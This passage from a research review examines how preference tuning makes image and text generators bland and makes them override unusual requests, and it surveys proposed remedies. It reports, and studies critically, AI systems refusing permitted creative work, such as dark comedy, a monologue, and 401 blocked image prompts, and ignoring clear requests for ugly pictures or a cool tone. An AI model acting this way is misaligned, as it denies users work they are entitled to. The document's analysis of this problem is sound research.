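One artist had liked earlier versions of DALL-E because some pictures came out "messed up and mushy". When she asked DALL-E 3 for a poorly rendered catfish, she got a complete, tidy picture with larger brush strokes. Another artist had made asymmetrical glitch art with Midjourney and wanted something similarly haunting from DALL-E 3. This artist told GPT-4 to act as an artist who hates cliché and had it revise the prompt over seven turns, but the pictures stayed symmetrical and pretty.

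These accounts fit what Guo and colleagues found when they asked generators for flawed pictures, and they also include the reason for the request. The artist considered the larger brush strokes a failure because she wanted a picture that looked unfinished, not one painted in a loose style, though a benchmark might score them as a success because they make the fish somewhat rougher than usual.

But the artists' accounts can't show why DALL-E 3 behaved this way. The artists couldn't try a version with less tuning, so we don't know whether one could have drawn a worse catfish. The study also used the default "vivid" style setting, which may have added some of the polish. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that stylistic bias could enter at many stages, including training data and human feedback.

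Artists can also be wrong about the cause. In *AI-Experiment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned image generators on the artist Hans Furer's work, using a separate set of pictures for each of five decades. Furer thought one result showed that the model didn't understand his work, because it had filled in the white border he usually leaves. The researchers then found support for the filled border in the training pictures.

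### Refusals, defaults and overrides

Many of the complaints in these workshops were about refusals. DALL-E 3's content filter blocked 401 of the artists' 2,092 attempts to make an image, or about 19 percent. Users can tell that a refused request has failed, but an override returns a picture with no sign of a problem. Loosening the filter would not make the catfish rougher, so the two problems also need different remedies.

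Taylor and colleagues group these problems under "straightening", a pull toward dominant social norms. The table separates them by what each artist asked for.

| Request | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A poorly rendered catfish | A finished picture with larger brush strokes | Override, if the model could draw a worse one |
| Pots like Juan Quezada's, with no pattern and no repeats | Pots with repeated patterns | Override, lack of skill or trouble with negation |
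| A tornado | A tornado with butterflies | Default, unless the prompt asked for a bleak scene |
| "Intimacy", tried 24 times | No same-sex couples, and five refusals | Default, plus refusals |
| A queer love poem, revised to contain no shame | A poem that still sounded ashamed to the artist | Override or lack of skill |
| A more explicit version of a homoerotic poem | An apology | Refusal |

A safety filter can also restrict style. Prompts that named the horror manga artist Junji Ito were more likely to be blocked, and prompts that named the animation company Studio Ghibli were less likely. This evidence is weak, because the researchers kept repeated prompts in the analysis and one artist wrote 713 of the 2,092 prompts. The words most associated with blocking include "banana", "condensed" and "milk", which suggests that a few people's repeated attempts shaped the list.

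*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops, starting in August 2023, in which 20 professional comedians wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The model stopped helping one comedian who writes dark jokes after it treated the material as a sign of suicide risk. Another comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, though the model did write a monologue from the perspective of a white man. These refusals were based on safety rules, even if the rules fit comedy badly.

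### Bland jokes and warmer letters

The comedians also disliked much of what the models did write. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Six called the output bland or generic, and several said that more prompting hardly helped. On a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work, the models averaged 54.6 out of 100, where 50 is mediocre.

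Mirowski and colleagues note that more elaborate prompting might have produced better material. They had tried this in Dramatron, a 2023 system for screenwriters and playwrights that starts from a one-sentence summary and generates characters, then a plot, then dialogue. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that takes the same approach, which Google DeepMind developed with 42 writing experts. The app first has the model list well-known stories to avoid, and it discards suggestions too similar to earlier ones. Some writers objected to its assumption that one kind of story structure suits every culture, which suggests that a writing tool's design, as well as its underlying model, can make stories conventional.

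*Fabula* also summarizes a 2024 analysis by Chakrabarty and colleagues of writers' concerns about co-writing with language models. These included repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralistic endings.

Loss of voice is a separate complaint, since a competent text can still not sound like its writer. In the workshops with GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, one artist wrote a deliberately cool letter to an artist whose work had helped train the models. GPT-4's edits made it "a lot warmer and less harsh". This resembles the student essays whose arguments changed during grammar correction, but the artist had asked for help with editing. It isn't clear whether she told the model to keep the tone, so the warmth may have been a poor default.

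*Decoding the Black Box* (2025) argues that chat assistants' habit of taking over a text and rephrasing it is especially awkward for poetry. A poet's wording is personal and carries much of what the poem is about, so changes that would be acceptable in a business email can ruin a poem.

### Why some artists prefer older image generators

The programmer Linus Lee generated a few hundred images with DALL-E 2 and the later, more capable Midjourney v6, often from short prompts such as "giving form to metaphor, watercolor on canvas". DALL-E 2's images used colour and contrast in surprising ways, usually kept to a single subject and interpreted vague prompts inventively. Midjourney's images were detailed throughout, used flatter colour and nearly always showed something concrete, often a realistic human figure. Lee admired the Midjourney images but found them less useful for abstract or ambiguous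 work.

Linus Lee suspects that preference tuning, which DALL-E 2 reportedly never had, is the cause. People comparing two pictures tend to pick the brighter and more detailed one, as shoppers do when they compare televisions in a store, but they might not want every picture to look like that. His explanation is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their training data and in how they construct an image. Most of the prompts were also vague, so the comparison shows more about what the systems produce by default than about whether they override what a user asks for.

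Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, and some of them also saw potential in the surreal look of image models, despite disliking generative AI overall. But artists who depend on an older model can lose access to it. OpenAI stopped supporting the DALL-E 2 website, saying that DALL-E 3 makes higher-quality images, a claim the artist who wanted the catfish disputed.

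*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a figure nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead" that Midjourney v6 produced for unrelated prompts. Adding style words changed the figure's appearance but didn't remove it. It tended to appear when a prompt was ambiguous or used terms the model didn't recognize, so it is better understood as a fallback than as an override of the user's intent.

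*Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that in workshops in India, prompts about Mughal miniatures often produced a generic royal court with a symmetrical palace and decorative clothing. The images failed to match the specific tradition people had named, but a lack of well-labelled miniatures in the training data could explain this without any influence from raters' taste.

### One declared taste or an average of many

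Krea, which makes image tools, blames averaging for the glossy look of generated images. In 2025 it worked with Black Forest Labs (BFL) on a version of BFL's Flux model tuned to the Krea team's own taste. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, describes the model as "opinionated".

The Krea team distinguished qualities that have a right answer, such as legible text and correct anatomy, from matters of taste. Collecting judgements from many people helps when there is a right answer. But if one person loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, combining their judgements can produce a model that pleases neither.

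Suppose one person rates a grainy fashion photograph 10 and a spare line drawing 2, while another rates them the other way round. Both give a tidy, symmetrical picture a 7. The average scores are 6, 6 and 7, so tuning toward the average favours the tidy picture even though it is neither person's first choice. This depends on both people finding the tidy picture fairly good. If each gave it a 5, the average would favour the other two.

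Krea reported that mixing tastes did produce compromises in practice. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of outside notes on the release, the mix led back to simple symmetrical compositions and soft textures. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is consistent with Flux Krea's strong results in the test of unusual requests.

A model tuned to its team's declared taste mainly helps people who share that taste. Someone who wants a different style still has to overcome the model's default, which could override a request just as an average taste can. Krea has since changed its approach. When it released Krea 2 in May 2026, the company said it wanted an "unopinionated" tool in which users supply reference images for style, mix them and set their strength (Krea, 2026). It still objects to a polished average, but now wants users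 to choose the style that replaces it.

In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues point out that automatic quality filters may reject a blurry image even when the blur is deliberate. They therefore used quality scores to remove only extremely poor images from the early training data. However, later training used a set of highly attractive images and a reward model for general aesthetics that was trained partly on in-house raters' choices. Krea 2 may be more flexible than its predecessor, but its outputs still lean toward a particular aesthetic.

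### Workarounds

Reference images let artists show a style they can't easily describe. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025) describes film-makers at Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hackathons who used them to keep a consistent look across scenes. Some also trained a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a model to a chosen set of images. The makers of the film *Round Table* based its style on hand sketches, then refined and assembled the generated pieces by hand. But a reference doesn't always override a model's defaults. When Linus Lee gave Midjourney examples to imitate, it copied their style but kept its usual dense detail and human silhouettes.

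Fine-tuning on an artist's own work can have the same limitation. *AI-Experiment* used an older and a newer model for each decade of Furer's work. For the 1980s, when he drew many faces and bodies, the newer model made sharper and more detailed pictures. It did worse on his abstract work from the 1990s, often adding patterns that looked like texture. The researchers suggest these patterns may come from the model's earlier training data.

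Writers can also fine-tune a model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers and three language models imitated well-known authors, and the researchers fine-tuned some versions of the models on an author's complete works. But Mirowski and colleagues note that writers mainly want to find their own voice, and a new writer may not have enough finished work to train on.

Prompting doesn't require training the model, but it can take more time than most people would spend to get one strange poem. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which experts shaped a model's poetic voice entirely through feedback in the conversation.

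### Contented users and people who stay away

These studies can't show how common the complaints are. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), most of the artists surveyed strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it. One illustrator had tried several tools and never got a usable result, an experience that a study of current users would miss. Eight of the 15 artists interviewed in spring 2024 had never used generative AI, though the researchers had invited people with positive or negative views.

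The comedians were a different kind of sample because all of them already used AI in their work. Mirowski and colleagues expected this to make the comedians' ratings more favourable, so the complaints about bland jokes are somewhat more convincing. Both groups worked with or talked about models that are now old, as did the artists who tried DALL-E 3.

*Map2Video* (2025) reports a survey of 34 film-makers who use AI video tools, recruited through online AI film-making communities. They valued speed, exploration and the chance to visualize scenes that would be too expensive to shoot. Besides problems with the generated video itself, their complaints included cost (eight film-makers) and tools that were hard to learn (five).

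Many writers also want help with only part of the work. Most of the 37 writers in *Holding the Line* (Behrooz, Tian and colleagues, 2024) were interested in some AI assistance, though some needed firm boundaries to feel comfortable with it. The 30 writers in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) found models more helpful for turning plans into text and reviewing drafts than for coming up with ideas. Several comedians used a model for a rough first draft or the structure of a sketch and wrote the punchlines themselves.

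Even the artists who struggled with DALL-E 3 sometimes wanted its usual style. A textile artist used its clear, realistic pictures to show clients her ideas, and a crochet artist used them as reference photos. Several artists in the group used GPT-4 to write or edit cover letters, where a conventional tone is an advantage.

Other artists use the typical result as material. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024), artists explored how image generators reproduce outsiders' views of Persian culture. One wanted to work with pictures that continued this historical pattern but "point it against itself". A generator that replaced the stereotype with a more accurate picture would have removed the subject of that artist's work.

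## Attempts to restore variety and fidelity

Each attempted remedy also tests what caused the loss of variety. If a different prompt makes a tuned model's answers more varied, the model could already produce that variety. If changing part of the training makes them more varied, that part probably contributed to the loss, although a change can also compensate for a loss that began elsewhere. Most researchers who tested remedies measured only variety, so we learn little from their results about whether a model will follow a request for something atypical, such as a badly drawn catfish.

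### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for five responses in one reply, each with an estimated probability. They instruct it to sample the responses at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, follows these instructions unchanged.

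Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several replies with their probabilities, is based on the idea that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. The typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities typically gets a list of different ones. In one test, a model continued a story from the words "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email from a new life in Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

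Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct prompting, as measured by embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
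| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, probably because the model can avoid repeating jokes already on it. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

The basic method reduced the quality of poems only slightly, according to scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though smaller models lost more than larger ones. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The extra variety was useful in at least one case, when Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 maths questions with each method and fine-tuned small models on them. Models trained on questions from verbalized sampling solved 36.1 percent of test problems on average, compared with 34.3 percent for plain lists and 30.6 percent for questions requested one at a time.

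These scores cover every answer in the list, so a user who reads only the first of five stories may still get a typical one.

### Is the variety erased or only hidden?

To see how much variety survives tuning, Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems at each stage of its training. The base model's variety score was 45.4 percent. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, less than a quarter of the base level. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30 percent throughout, and after DPO it was 66.8 percent of the base model's score.

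So a good part of the variety that seems lost is only hidden. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 test, in which switching off written reasoning restored almost no variety. That result suggests that written reasoning didn't cause the narrowing, but because the test kept the same request, it leaves open whether a different prompt could have brought out other answers. Trying verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would test this more directly.

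The 66.8 percent figure compares poems produced in different ways, though. The base model wrote its poems one at a time, while the tuned model could make each poem in a list differ from those before it, so equal scores wouldn't mean that the two models write the same range of poems. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a paper on sampling rules, warns that raw variety scores mislead when many outputs are poor, so some of the missing third may be no loss.

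A test on US states gives better evidence that the original distribution survives. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states with probabilities and averaged the results of ten trials. The averages closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, whereas direct prompting mostly gave California and Texas. A model can learn which states people mention most, but it's less clear that it also learns how common different kinds of story are.

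The prompt's success also doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing. Asking for a list could recover alternatives regardless of what had suppressed them, and about 70 percent of Tülu 3's loss of variety under direct prompting came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for variety that tuned models have but rarely show, though they did not try to bring it out. They collected 1.1 million poems from 16 tuned models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Each could rhyme thousands of different words, from 3,794 for the weakest model to 6,929 for the strongest, but seldom used most of these rhymes. The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 percent of all rhymes, compared with 12 percent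 in a collection of published poems. That collection has only 1,442 poems, so the comparison is rough.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models can write varied poems but avoid doing so, and they advise users to ask for something unusual. Their conclusion goes a bit too far. The prompts covered 248 subjects, and a rare rhyme may appear only because it suited an unusual subject. A large vocabulary across all prompts therefore doesn't show that a model can give many different answers to one prompt. They also didn't check whether the poems kept to the requested form.

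Changing a model's weights directly can also increase variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tests this on a task in which models list words as unrelated to one another as possible. Before the change, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its answers on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. The change cut that share by 10.2 percentage points. This is more evidence that tuned models can still produce alternatives, at least for single words.

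### Changing the reward or the pairs

Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. α controls how strongly tuning spreads out the model's outputs, while β still controls the pull toward the starting model. In theory, this raises each output's probability under ordinary tuning to the power β/α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If raters prefer one output over another 60 to 40 and β is 0.1, ordinary tuning turns even starting odds into 58 to 1. With α at twice β, the odds would be about 7.6 to 1.

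Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of one token at a time. When the temperature acts on each token, one bad token can derail the rest of the answer. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for stories about a doctor at a temperature of 1.4, and one story broke down into fragments of code. Stories from Soft Preference Learning were similarly varied but stayed readable, though not always coherent.

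On Mistral 7B, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature across all nine pairings of three variety measures and three quality measures. On six of the pairings, it also beat every sampling method tested. Quality still fell as variety rose. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, where the model had 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning did 10 percent better, since different approaches are more useful when the usual one fails.

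The formula helps explain this drawback. Matching the split among raters exactly requires α to be 1. If β stays at 0.1, the starting model's probabilities are then raised to the power 0.1, so an answer it considers a million times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely, before rewards are taken into account. Those low probabilities do much to keep out nonsense, and Slocum and colleagues found that a moderate α worked best.

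GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged and adjust the reward. Each output above a quality threshold gets a bonus that offsets its rarity in the starting model. In the earlier example, where algebra was 15 times as likely as geometry, a β of 0.1 would give the geometry solution an extra 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27. The ideal tuned model would then use the two methods equally often.

In a simple test, they rewarded a model for answering either 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, while many of the runs with rescaled rewards came close to an even split. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model gave an average of 3.9 meaningfully different answers per prompt. Rescaling raised this to 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the form of the KL penalty, though the smaller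 gain is within the margin of error. Rescaling didn't increase the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which stayed at about 0.19, compared with 0.22 before training. Quality barely fell, and a separate reward model scored the answers from the rescaled training higher.

A third approach keeps the tuning algorithm but changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. DPO pipelines often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by using another language model as a judge.

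In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, it named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. After DPO with fresh pairs generated during training, an average of 8.5 percent of entries were unique, compared with 54.1 percent under the new way of choosing pairs, with about the same quality score. The paper's abstract describes this as 45.6 percent more diverse, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the share of unique entries was more than six times as high.

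Quality hardly mattered for those answers, since any name will do for an invented person. A harder task was to list five words for a story with a given title. Compared with DPO, the method produced 74.6 percent more distinct words and scored 6.4 percent lower on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn the words into one-paragraph stories. These had only about 15 percent more distinct words than stories based on DPO's lists, and scored 2 percent lower on quality. Much of the variety in the word lists was evidently lost when the model wrote the stories. All of these quality scores come from a reward model, not from readers.

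These experiments support the theory that the objective and the choice of pairs both affect variety, because the researchers changed them while keeping the starting model the same. The experiments don't show how much of the narrowing in commercial models comes from either. Llama had already been through assistant training, so the new pairs may have compensated for losses from earlier stages. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other approaches that also seem able to compensate for such losses, including training on many valid answers to each prompt and rewarding novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

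### Correcting an image reward model

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that get high reward scores by producing images that look alike. They call this "preference mode collapse". The images share a glossy style, the same kind of face or overexposure.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, D2-Align, corrects the reward model. The reward model HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into embeddings and gives a higher score the closer they are. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. They kept the generator fixed and learned a shift in the prompt's embedding instead of choosing such words by hand. They then fixed the shift and tuned the generator on the corrected scores.

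The test used 3,200 new prompts that name particular kinds of face, art style, layout or lighting. The table compares Flux Dev with three versions tuned on HPSv2.1. DanceGRPO is the method used to tune DanceFlux, and Flow-GRPO is a similar method with a KL penalty.

| | Flux Dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D2-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
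| Coverage of art styles | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Variation in lighting and tone | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on GenEval, a test of prompt following | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Score from HPSv2.1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The two generators with the highest reward scores did worst on everything else. D2-Align had a somewhat lower reward score and lost a little prompt accuracy, but it was at least as varied as Flux Dev on every measure of variety. Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the correction, and it did worse on everything they measured. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model's bias caused some of the collapse.

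The correction may work for a simpler reason than they suggest. They learned the shift by raising the scores of pictures the generator made before tuning, so the corrected reward may partly favour pictures that look like those. This would preserve variety, but also any polish that Flux Dev already had.

### Pushing away from a named quality

Putting a "not" in an image generator's ordinary prompt often fails, and asking for a scientist without glasses can even make glasses more likely. The usual solution is a separate negative prompt that lists what to leave out. The generator computes one prediction from each prompt and pushes the picture away from the negative one. This doubles the computation and fails in the fastest generators, which make a picture in eight steps or fewer.

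*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) presents Value Sign Flip, a method for these generators that works inside the attention mechanism. In attention, each patch of the image takes in information from the prompt's words, mostly from those it matches best. Value Sign Flip adds the words of the negative prompt but reverses the sign of their information. If the negative prompt includes "wheels", a patch that starts to look like a wheel matches that word strongly, so the reversed signal pushes it away from becoming one. Patches that look nothing like a wheel hardly change.

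Guo and Du tested it on 200 prompts that ask for an object without one of its essential parts, such as a bicycle without wheels. A language model that can interpret images judged the results.

| | Left out the unwanted part | Followed the main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% |
| Usual method, on a slower generator | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% |
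| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 97.8% |

The improvement is large, but even the strong setting failed almost half the time, and it more often lost the main subject. GPT-4o, without using the method, did better but took about 47 seconds per picture instead of three. Guo and Du did not use two popular reward models to measure quality because those models might score a picture lower just for showing an unusual object.

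### Help for someone who wants one odd thing

More variety alone doesn't help a user who wants a specific, unusual output. The table shows which of the two problems researchers tested each remedy on.

| Remedy | Variety | Fidelity to unusual requests |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | yes | no |
| Soft Preference Learning | yes | no |
| Reward rescaling | yes | no |
| Choosing rare, high-scoring answers | yes | no |
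| D2-Align | yes | partly, with named styles and lighting |
| Value Sign Flip | no | yes, mainly with missing parts |

D2-Align is marked "partly" because its variety scores mostly measure how much the pictures differ, not whether each one matches its prompt. In the published examples, though, it produced dark and black-and-white pictures on request, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO kept their usual look. The prompts described don't include a request for an ugly picture.

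Methods that only increase variety can sometimes improve fidelity too. In the earlier example, a model had 16 ways to follow an odd request and one stock answer, and strong typicality bias cut compliance from 80 percent to 0.15 percent. Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β would raise it to about 13 percent. The method helps less when the reward favours the wrong picture. In the example where the user got the requested picture one time in eight, the same setting would raise that to about 27 percent. Increasing α further could never raise it above half, because the method evens out the odds without reversing them. Reward rescaling and selecting rare answers both promote only outputs that already score well, so if the reward model penalises blur heavily enough, neither will promote the blurred photograph.

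Value Sign Flip acts on the request itself, so a user could in principle name "sharp" or "polished" as the quality to avoid. Guo and Du show a few deliberately ugly and abstract pictures made with it, but these examples don't show how often it works. Negative prompts are also indirect. Avoiding sharpness could produce soft focus, grain or smeared paint, and the user may want only one of these.

Another option is a personalized reward model, which learns to score outputs as one person would, using that person's ratings or other information about their taste. This avoids the compromise between tastes that Krea described. Guo and colleagues describe a proposal by Jin and Chua for small add-ons fitted to individual users, and AttriCtrl, a system that lets users set qualities such as brightness, detail and realism. Neither project covered deliberate ugliness, so it's unclear how well either would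 handle it.

Even a perfect model of someone's taste can get a particular request wrong. A wedding photographer who has picked sharp pictures for years may want a blurred one for a memorial card. A reward model trained on those choices would favour sharpness even more strongly than one trained on average preferences. Personalization suits people whose tastes are consistently unusual, but someone with ordinary taste and one odd request needs a reward that gives the prompt priority over past preferences.

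The most direct remedy is to train on unusual requests for which an unusual output is correct. Pyatko's raters did this for full wine glasses, and Arif and colleagues did it with requests to break local customs. Both attempts worked on the kind of request used in training, but neither was shown to carry over to very different requests. This training can also give a model a new stock response. Arif and colleagues' retrained model nearly always added a reminder about the usual custom.

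## When a model should follow an unusual request

Developers who train a model on unusual requests have to decide which ones it should follow. If they treat all of them as mistakes, the model can learn to ignore sincere wishes, such as a host's request that guests keep their shoes on. But a model trained to take every unusual request as sincere would also act on typing errors and on the few requests that would hurt somebody.

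### The case for deference

Guo and colleagues treat an image generator as an extension of the user's agency, because people use it to make things, much as they use Photoshop. Someone who told Photoshop to blur a photograph would think the program was broken if it sharpened it instead. By the same reasoning, a generator's built-in taste should matter only where the user hasn't expressed a preference.

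They also doubt that anyone has the average taste. A population has a statistical average preference, but a model tuned to it serves "an imaginary, abstract person". Simple arithmetic supports them. If 80 percent of people side with the majority on each of the 12 image qualities in their test, and those preferences are independent, only about 7 percent side with it on all 12. Real tastes are correlated, so the true share would be higher, and someone who differs on one minor quality may hardly care. Still, most people could be in the minority on at least one quality.

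Users may also adapt to the model. Guo and colleagues call this reversed alignment: developers set out to align the model with people, and the model ends up aligning its users with the collective taste it has learned. They argue that a polished picture in place of a murky one also implies that the user's idea was wrong. (In their conclusion, they use the same term for tuning toward an imaginary average, which is a different claim.)

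These studies don't measure whether users change. The closest evidence is that podcast listeners made slightly narrower choices outside the recommended shelf, but that has other explanations. Reversed alignment could also happen without any change in taste, if people still like murky pictures but learn that asking for them is a waste of time. Tracking the same users' prompts over several months could show whether they make fewer unusual requests after earlier ones fail. Having those users judge pairs of pictures at the start and end would show whether their taste had changed too.

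Guo and colleagues suspect that some developers steer away from unusual output to protect their own reputation, legal position or marketing. They call this pre-emptive governance, a term from the philosopher Seth Lazar, because the developer decides in advance what people can make and leaves them no way to dissent. That last claim is too strong while people can switch to other generators, such as Nano Banana, that will draw ugly pictures. But switching doesn't help someone whose employer pays for only one tool, or who assumes that every generator has the same limits.

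### When a score stands in for taste

Guo and colleagues also draw on a 2024 paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about value capture. As they summarize it, value capture happens when people encounter a simplified, often numerical version of a rich value and start basing their decisions on the simple version. Someone who takes up walking for their health may end up chasing a step count, and grades or likes can have the same effect. People adopt these measures because they are clear, but doing so can change the point of an activity and mean giving up some autonomy to whoever designed the measure.

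Reward models reduce beauty to one score, though people have always disagreed about what is beautiful. The comparison with value capture fits developers better than it fits models, which have no richer idea of beauty to lose. A developer who began by wanting good pictures may end up wanting a higher place on a leaderboard. On HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard, the average score of the paintings that Guo and colleagues tested would rank tenth out of 12. A team that took this ranking seriously would train its generator to make pictures less like paintings. Value capture would affect users only if they began to judge their own pictures by the same standard, and nobody has measured whether they do.

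According to Guo and colleagues, Helliwell argues in a 2024 paper on alignment and creativity that we may not want AI to match human values completely in aesthetics, and supports what Peterson calls moderate value alignment. Art history gives this view some support. Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected at first because they broke with the taste of the time, so a generator aligned with common taste in 1905 would have been little use to an artist like Matisse. The Dadaists used deliberate ugliness to confront the First World War.

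A model that is only partially aligned with common values won't necessarily follow its user. A generator biased toward strange images could override requests just as much, for example by giving something surreal to someone who asked for a plain wedding portrait. Helliwell's argument supports loosening the pull of common taste, but the reason to follow a particular person's request is that the picture is theirs.

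### The case for typical defaults

Most prompts leave nearly everything unspecified. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who pastes in only an error message, hoping for an explanation. A model serves this user well by guessing what people typically want. Users would soon tire of a model that always asked about lighting, angle and mood before drawing a dog.

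*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well answers written for the average user suit individual users. Each simulated user cared about a few features of an answer, such as worked examples or a formal tone. On the paper's scale, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100. With no questions asked, answers written for the average user scored between 72 and 82. This is fairly good evidence that the average is a strong starting point when someone hasn't expressed a preference, but weak evidence about people who want something unusual, such as blur, because the simulated users made ordinary requests.

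Odd wording is also often a mistake. People leave out a "not", type the wrong number or forget to delete a line from an earlier prompt, and a literal response to any of these is unhelpful. Assuming a mistake is therefore a sensible habit, but it failed when the reasoning models rejected the literal reading of a puzzle about infertile rabbits.

Most people like polished pictures, and Guo and colleagues consider the objection that pleasing this majority is a practical design choice. They reply that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to it, and that nobody needs to lose, because some generators already make both attractive pictures and deliberately ugly ones. This is a good reply to the objection, since a person who wants a sharp photograph loses nothing when somebody else gets a blurred one. But it doesn't address slips in a user's wording, where following the words and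 correcting them are both attempts to serve the same user.

An unusual request can also affect people other than the user. A teacher may want a chemistry handout with deliberate mistakes for pupils to find, but if the handout circulates without its answers, someone may believe it. The teacher's clear intention doesn't settle whether the request is harmless. Developers can define harm too broadly, though. Guo and colleagues report that earlier safety research labelled some images as violence or self-harm only because they showed negative emotions. A picture of a lonely man at a bus stop may be unpleasant to look at, but it doesn't harm anyone.

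The arguments for typical defaults are mostly about details the user leaves out, so they conflict less than they seem to with the arguments for deferring to what the user specifies. The hard cases are requests that are clearly worded but may be a mistake, and requests that could harm someone else.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. The company's own hard rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Guidelines, such as those on style, come last, and even an implied request can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

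OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion essay, describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Only explicit instructions can override defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so that these defaults don't drift unnoticed. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. By these rules, a model should follow a clear request for an ugly picture or a dull story.

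The rules on intended meaning are less protective of unusual requests. OpenAI tells its models to look past the literal wording to the user's intent and context, and to assume by default that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Models should also typically ignore instructions they suspect are mistaken, because OpenAI counts these as inapplicable. On its own, this rule would let a model ignore a request for blur because it looked like a mistake.

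Other passages limit the damage: if the user may have mistyped something, the model should lean toward asking before it takes any potentially harmful or wasteful action. If the intent is unclear, it can make a safe guess, stating its assumptions where appropriate. But generating one more picture takes little time or computing power, so a model could reasonably conclude that it needn't ask. The rules therefore leave a gap for requests that are merely odd and easy to fulfil, and most overrides in image generation involve such requests.

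These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. Both added guidance about teenagers, and the August revision also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

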